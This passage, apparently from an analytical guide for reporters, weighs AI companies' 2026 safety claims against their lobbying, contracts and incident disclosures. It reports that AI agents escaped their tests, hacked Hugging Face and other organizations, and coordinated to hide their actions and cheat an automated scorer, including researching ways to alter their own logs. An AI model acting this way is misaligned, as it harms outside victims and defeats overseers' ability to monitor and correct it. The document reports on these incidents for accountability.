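The draft bill would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent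 risk of these kinds would have 72 hours to report it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would need no license, the government would have to prove the imminent risk in court, and the bill would override some state laws.

Politico noted that the language in Anthropic's draft resembled California legislation, including SB 53. The resemblance is partly superficial, because SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to help define the dangers a company must plan for, while the draft uses them to set the point at which the government may step in. A threshold that is sensible for planning may be far too late for intervention, because a danger that is already imminent may be impossible to stop.

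Safety advocates, including some who are normally friendly to the company, were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought Anthropic's draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now, and that passing a weak law could prevent a stronger one for years. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive. Anthropic confirmed the leaked text was genuine.

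Anthropic first replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" from a framework it had promoted openly since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, added that policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as legislation and that the draft did not include everything the company would like. Some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were too new to have become legal text. Anthropic also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei later said he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond what he intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

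Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected Cimino's explanation. He argued that legislators treat a company's draft as what the company is asking for, and so assume it can do without anything the draft omits. This seems right as a point about bargaining, since a lobbyist who wanted strict rules would normally ask for them first and compromise later. A defender could reply that the current Congress may be willing to pass only a modest bill, but that defense is weaker because a stronger bill was under consideration.

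The draft bill is serious evidence that Anthropic's lobbying doesn't match its warnings. According to Mowshowitz, the company was still circulating it in September, the month of Amodei's essay, though it neither required embedded evaluators nor provided for a slowdown. The draft is weaker evidence that Amodei didn't mean what he wrote. Lobbyists may have been working from an older plan, and he may not have read the bill, which would be careless rather than deceitful. But someone who thinks the technology may destroy humanity has an unusually strong reason to read it. The revised version will be a fairer test, and analysts should check whether it includes the evaluators and any power to slow development.

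### Campaign money

Companies and their executives also spend money on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, unlike "dark money" groups.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million ahead of the November 2026 elections. Not all of that money opposes regulation, because the donors include both OpenAI's side and Anthropic's, which back rival networks. Leading the Future draws much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in the company. It favors a light federal standard and has fought state lawmakers who want more. Public First supports safety rules, and Anthropic gave Public First's political organization $20 million in February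 2026. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation.

The two networks spent on opposite sides of a congressional primary in New York City. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, lost that primary in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed the federal election records. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, on this race. The $21.3 million combines money for and against Bores, so it does not show how much the industry spent to defeat him. A reporter can find the two amounts separately in the election commission's records.

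Reporters should also distinguish a company's money from its executives' money. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes committees "backed by OpenAI" that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The largest donor connected to the company is Greg Brockman, its president. He helps run OpenAI, and his money was used against a legislator whose bill OpenAI said it supported once it was law. OpenAI can say that an executive may spend his own fortune as he likes, but it owes the public an explanation of whether his spending or its stated support for the bill represents its view. The evidence table should list OpenAI and Brockman in separate rows.

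Election records have gaps too. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to closely contested general election races, probably because AI had become unpopular with voters in both parties and open support from its backers could hurt a candidate. The industry doesn't seem to have been losing interest in politics, since Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash in late October.

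Anthropic's campaign spending is limited evidence of sincerity, because the company spent $20 million to help elect people who would regulate it. But the sum is small for a company with $16.8 billion in revenue in a single quarter, and the leaked bill shows that the regulation it has in mind may be mild. In OpenAI's case, the money is evidence that at least one of its leaders puts a high priority on avoiding state safety laws.

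### The Pentagon contracts

Military work matters here because a developer that fears losing control of its models has particular reason to keep them away from weapons. A contract also shows, unlike a published policy, what a company accepted when a powerful customer wanted something.

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its technology until early 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban on weapons and surveillance the following year. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

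All four companies agreed to help the Pentagon refine AI for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". They also agreed to share forecasts of AI's progress and to brief officials on the risks of future models. OpenAI's contract of February 27, 2026 provides for its engineers to work alongside military staff, including in "warfighting support settings". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the records cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. Her claim goes slightly beyond the evidence in the documents, because "autonomous systems" could equally mean weapons or software that manages supplies.

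The promised risk briefings would be a good test of the extinction warnings. If a company tells the public that AI could kill everyone, it should be telling the Pentagon the same in private. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, suspects that the companies' forecasts favor speculative dangers that suit their interests. The released papers do not settle the question, but a journalist could request the briefings.

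OpenAI says that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders cannot confirm how strong these limits are, because the government blacked out the whole section on oversight. The records for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. The two companies may have accepted weaker terms, but such a section would most likely appear in their contracts for classified networks, which the government had not yet released.

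Even a real document can easily mislead. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) quotes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" from one of the contract papers. OpenAI said that the paper was a draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept, which published the article, had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers were labeled as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. One can fairly report that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but whether OpenAI agreed to provide one remains in dispute. The Intercept printed the denials and disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

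xAI has gone furthest toward weapons. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that it had bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's part in the contest covered only turning spoken commands into digital instructions. In 2018 Musk signed a pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Drone software need not be lethal, so the bid does not prove that he broke his word, but xAI should have to explain how it fits.

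### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic is the clearest case of a frontier developer losing government business over a stated limit. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use AI companies' models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to sign a contract that didn't prohibit domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". DW reported that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

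The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, which is little to a company of Anthropic's size. The designation was a far greater threat, because it could frighten off businesses that work with the government. The Pentagon had threatened the designation before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew roughly what it was risking. A federal judge found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but a divided appeals court upheld a designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in its share filing that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, Nolan reported.

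This refusal was a costly signal, and it counts against the idea that Anthropic drops every principle when money is at stake. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic acts on its warnings about extinction, because surveillance has little to do with human survival and a company that objected to autonomous weapons on ordinary moral grounds would have refused too. The refusal may also have won Anthropic admirers among customers and recruits, which would have offset some of the cost.

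Anthropic did accept military work. It had signed the 2025 contract like the others, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command used its models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, even after the ban. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized its "questionable military engagements". When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

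## Using incident reports, outside evaluators and insiders

Companies write their own policies, filings and lobbying letters, and a careful company can leave a good deal out of them. It is harder for a company to control what becomes known about an accident, because victims, outside investigators, regulators and employees who quit also have evidence. These people have interests and blind spots too, and some work on terms the company set, so a reporter should grade their claims as strictly as the company's.

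### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests. AI agents running on those models got out of their test environment and, although nobody had told them to attack a real company, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days, they took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

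Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described an intrusion by autonomous AI agents that the company had detected and contained. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind it and had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. One of OpenAI's security alerts went off on July 19. Staff traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on July 20, and the company said so publicly on July 21.

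In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate because the alert was internal, and OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. But a reporter who quoted only the first sentence would credit OpenAI with catching an attack that Hugging Face had caught and made public three days before the alert. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cited a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI had been unaware of the attack until Hugging Face's post. The timeline that OpenAI later published fits their account.

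The more damaging facts came out on August 26. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp how significant this was, and hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

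The events in May matter more than the attack itself for testing OpenAI's extinction warnings. Its leaders have warned about loss of control for years. Employees saw a small, early case of it, but the company did not begin shutting down the tests for more than seven weeks. That is good evidence that the warnings had not shaped how OpenAI monitored its own models. It is much weaker evidence that its leaders did not believe the warnings, since an organization can sincerely fear something and still monitor it badly.

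OpenAI's response was expensive. The company locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed frontier training runs and tightened its monitoring. But the attack was already public by then, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have done much the same.

### Volunteered, forced or late

How much a disclosure counts as evidence depends on whether the public would have found out anyway and how long the company had known. OpenAI acted quickly, naming itself within a day of tracing the attack. But Hugging Face had already published, hired forensic specialists and gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly count on staying anonymous. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The August report was more voluntary. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not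 have to publish that much detail.

Anthropic was under less pressure. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had begun searching the records of 141,006 test runs. The two affected organizations it had reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret, and it deserves credit for disclosing them. But the earliest dated from April, and Anthropic might not have searched the records without OpenAI's disclosure.

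In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the first. The original search had skipped a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for the research group METR, so METR's involvement led to the discovery before METR had reported anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

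Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given instructions that described a simulation and seemed to believe them. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When a correction makes a company look worse, the corrected account is more believable than the original. Reporters should also treat any company's explanation in the first week after an incident as provisional, and check again a couple of months later.

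A fifth incident came to light when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged this.

| Disclosure | How it came about | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 21: its agents attacked Hugging Face | One day after tracing the attack, with the victim already public | Prompt, under pressure |
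| OpenAI, August 26: a team saw signs in May | In a report more detailed than the law demanded | Volunteered, three months late |
| Anthropic, July 30: three incidents | Six days after finding them; the victims it reached had not noticed | Volunteered, but the earliest was about three months old |
| Anthropic, September: a fourth incident, from January | Found while preparing for an outside review | Volunteered, about eight months after the event |
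| UK AI Security Institute, August 4: a further Claude incident | Found in the government's own tests | Made by someone else |

Letters from legislators are useful because they list what a company has declined to answer. On September 2 Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's reply to his first letter was "insufficient". Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for or told him how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits. He had also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and there was a fourth. Anthropic learned of it in August, and a reporter could ask on which day, to establish whether the company knew when it sent its reply on August 24.

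### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work on site for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

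Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked, so that it would not catch them cheating. OpenAI had written in July that its models broke in to get the answers to the test, and news coverage repeated this, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers. Some agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, which would have accepted their answers anyway.

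Many agents coordinated to hide what they had done, which makes the incident more relevant to warnings about loss of control than the theft of some test answers would have been. But Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a blog post that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", as opposed to the scorer. He also attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model and only about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI went on to release.

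OpenAI limited the investigators to the agents' behavior from June 26 to July 13. It excluded the earlier signs in training, the quality of its safeguards and how well it had investigated itself. The investigation is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI handled them responsibly, so reports that outsiders had cleared or condemned the company would be wrong.

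OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, and it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future accidents. This concern influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Few reviewers disclose such a concern, but it presumably also influences those who don't mention it.

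The same evaluator can work under very different terms of access. METR (2025) reviewed the methods of some OpenAI safety experiments under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published text. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

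Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it access to far more data. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers speed up. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers can see its conclusions and know that most of the best evidence for them is missing, which is frustrating but much better than not knowing.

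METR used its access to publicly disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact non-public details but evidently could not suppress that conclusion. Published disagreement like this is one of the better signs that an evaluator is independent, and reporters should look for it if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promises to admit embedded evaluators.

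METR has also signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information. Before relying on the results, a reporter should check who chose the questions, what METR saw and what Anthropic could remove.

### What companies must report by law

So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves which incidents to investigate and publish. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to log incidents systematically and give independent researchers access to the worst ones, and it has documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies. New laws require companies to report some incidents, but most of these reports go to officials. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) give the main state deadlines.

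| Law | Duty | What a reporter can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | The company's published safety framework, and from 2027 an anonymized yearly summary of incidents; the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The published framework, and annual reports from a new state oversight office |
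| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Pay for a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 | No audit before 2028; until then, whatever the company will tell about its auditor and the terms |
| The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general models since August 2026 | Report serious incidents with the most capable models to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Public statements and final decisions; the Commission can refuse to release documents while it investigates |

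The definitions are narrower than they sound. Most of the categories of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and it is debatable whether agents that plotted to fool an automatic scorer were deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI, which is based in California, may therefore not have had to report the attack under SB 53.

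If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the deadline for reporting it was August 4. A reporter can ask the company whether it filed a report, on what date, and if it did not, why it thought the law did not apply. The reporter can record the answer, or a refusal to answer, in the evidence table. The state's later summary is anonymized, so it is unlikely to show whether OpenAI filed.

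The European case shows how easily reports can overstate the status of an inquiry. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. In December, however, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. In early December, it was therefore accurate to say that the Commission had questioned both companies and was reportedly preparing to investigate them.

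A formal investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. But it may fail, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers them. An acquittal on those grounds would not show how careful the companies had been. The factual findings in a decision may be more useful to a reporter than the penalty.

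The AI Incident Database, a free public catalog, is convenient for looking up dates and finding earlier cases. Its entry on the Hugging Face attack draws on others' published accounts, so it should not count as an additional source.

### How to grade an insider

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who backed him, know far more about frontier AI than most people who write about it. But critics complained that Coxon gave little inside detail, and the complaint is partly fair. The public learned from his resignation how worried he was, but not much about what he had seen.

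Four questions help in weighing an insider's claim: whether he witnessed what he describes, whether there are documents, whether anyone who does not depend on him has confirmed it, and what he lost by speaking. The first three help show whether he is right. What he lost is evidence of his honesty, but people sometimes give up a great deal for a mistaken belief.

A workable rule is to report a claim as established if the speaker has first-hand knowledge and either a document or an independent person supports it. A first-hand claim without that support should be attributed to the speaker by name. Anything else is opinion, which may still be worth printing.

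| Claim | First-hand? | Documents or confirmation | Cost of speaking | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI companies are gambling with people's lives | Partly; he worked at one, but this is a judgment | Colleagues agreed, though they work for the same company | His job | As an informed opinion |
| Hubinger: more than a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade | No, it is a forecast | Surveyed researchers gave broadly similar figures | Perhaps some favor with his employer | As his estimate, beside others |
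| Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Yes, he leads the research | Outside graders found no explicit safety strategy at any leading company | The same, shortly before a share sale | As established, with his name |
| Jan Leike: OpenAI's superalignment team was short of computing power | Yes, he led the team | About half a dozen unnamed people told *Fortune* much the same | He had already resigned | As well supported, noting that the sources may overlap |

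Hubinger's claim about whether his own team had a plan deserves more weight than his percentage estimate about the next ten years, because he would know about the plan but has no special insight into the next decade. News stories nevertheless led with the percentage.

Grades can also change. Reuters' unnamed sources said OpenAI had not known about the attack until Hugging Face published, and readers had no way to check. Five weeks after admitting its involvement, OpenAI released a timeline that confirmed the sources' account. A company's admission against its own interest is about the best confirmation an anonymous source can get, so old claims are worth rechecking whenever a company publishes a new report.

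### Agreements that keep former staff quiet

A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticize a company, which employees usually make when they leave. It differs from a confidentiality term, which protects secrets but leaves the person free to give an opinion. Someone bound by a non-disparagement term may be forbidden to criticize the company even when the criticism rests on public facts.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees for a lifelong promise of this kind. Those who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose count of OpenAI's safety researchers appeared in *Fortune* that August, had refused to sign, even though he believed this meant giving up most of his family's wealth.

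Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

Until then, a reporter might have misread the scarcity of critics among OpenAI's former employees as a sign that they had few complaints. Their silence was worthless as evidence because people afraid of losing their savings would have been as quiet as contented people. Such terms also distort comparisons between companies. A company that lets people speak may look worse than one that pays them not to, because it will have more public critics.

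Anthropic's record on this is better but not perfect. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, though it had never tied them to equity. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. If that policy still held in September 2026, Coxon was free to criticize Anthropic but probably not to reveal its secrets. He may have offered harsh criticism with few specifics because he could not disclose them or because he had none, and outsiders cannot tell which from his statement alone.

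The law helps only a little, because SB 53 protects certain employees when they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not when they talk to journalists. A reporter who interviews a former employee should therefore ask what he signed, whether he may talk about it, and whether any of his shares depend on it. The company can answer the same questions and supply a blank copy of its current exit agreement.

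## A worked test: the 2026 calls to slow AI development

Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, published on September 12, 2026, is a good case for applying the whole procedure. He made a promise that outsiders can check, rival executives responded the same day, and by early December there were nearly three months of conduct to compare with what they had said.

### One promise and two appeals

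In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had started to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a swarm of agents could behave. He then proposed three steps.

First, every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators "ongoing" access. The evaluators would check the company's safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of these agreements are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

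Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to the evaluators at once, so that step is a promise. The other two are appeals.

The essay's statement that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" belongs in the evidence table as an appeal to the whole industry, though it sounds like a promise about Anthropic's own work. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he named no rate that Anthropic would stay below. Evidence that Anthropic is training a new model would therefore not show that it broke a promise.

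Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. An analyst can compare any delay that follows with that figure.

### What the other executives agreed to

Altman's and Musk's support for the essay did not by itself commit them to anything, so the evidence table needs a separate entry for whatever each of them pledged to do.

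OpenAI had made its own promise three days before the essay. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that OpenAI would "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard" when going ahead posed an unacceptable risk. This goes further than OpenAI's November 2025 recommendations, which covered only deployment and did not single out OpenAI, but the company still decides which risks are unacceptable.

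Lehane also offered to build voluntary standards with other labs, with or without government support. Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a pause with rivals, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). After Amodei's essay, OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators.

In the same post, Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement could only affect whether the governor signed them.

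Karpf mentioned no commitment by xAI, so Musk can't be scored until someone finds one. The evidence that Hassabis agreed is even weaker. Chen (2026) listed him among Amodei's backers, but only in passing, in a short guide to risk management titled *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call*. A reporter should find Hassabis's own words before printing that he agreed.

### The record to early December

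| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | METR staff begin an assessment inside Anthropic |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week stop to some of its training |
| September 9 | OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot safeguard |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his first essay |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models |
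| September 28 | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that METR has employee-like access |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 18 | OpenAI publishes its new safety rules |
| Second half of November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
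| November 30 | Amodei publishes his second essay and discloses a training delay |

Amodei's essay caused neither METR's work inside Anthropic nor OpenAI's first pause, because both came earlier. METR was already at work there a month before Amodei promised to let evaluators in.

The November releases are weak evidence about how the companies have behaved since September, even though they seem at odds with a call to slow down. Neither company had promised to stop releasing models, and most of the training behind a November release may have happened before the essay was published.

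Anthropic also went ahead with the share sale that Karpf had criticized it for not delaying. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, pointed out that Amodei's second essay on pacing appeared less than two weeks after the stock-market debut. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for staying ahead because a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, though he acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This argument is a version of the race defense, and it would excuse the listing whether or not the company feared AI.

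### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic announced progress on its promise after 33 days. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. By then Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

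News reports of the terms need careful reading. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto, under a headline saying Anthropic would not be able to silence them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Both accounts are right, but the redaction power matters a good deal because Anthropic went on to redact a lot of evidence.

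METR's first large assessment under high access ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. That comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

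The assessment shows that insiders can see evidence the public can't. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate on the central estimate, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's staff had.

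METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. This evidence doesn't show hypocrisy, although readers might infer it from the headline of Scripps News' report on the finding, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Most of the speedup came before September, and it was the first reason Amodei gave for slowing down. If METR repeats the measurement in the autumn of 2027 and finds no slowdown, that will be much harder to explain.

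Critics object to the arrangement. Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have power because the government puts them there. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, he argued, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on its client Enron. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) argued that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees.

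To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic says they should not own its shares or depend on it for money. That addresses conflicts that exist when an evaluator starts, but not the hope of a job at Anthropic later. A reporter could ask whether METR's staff have agreed to wait before joining a company they have assessed. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold, which is some evidence of its independence.

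Karpf's broader complaint, that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, is less fair. Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. He also conceded that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Amodei and his critics agree that voluntary reporting is not enough, but they disagree about whether voluntary evaluators are a step toward a law or a substitute for one.

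METR's presence shows that Anthropic has started to keep its promise. But Amodei promised "ongoing" access, and the evaluators were supposed to verify the company's commitments and examine its training methods. A single assessment of how fast research is going covers only part of that, and METR's investigation of Anthropic's four security incidents will cover some more.

### What a six-week delay costs

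On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic did this mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

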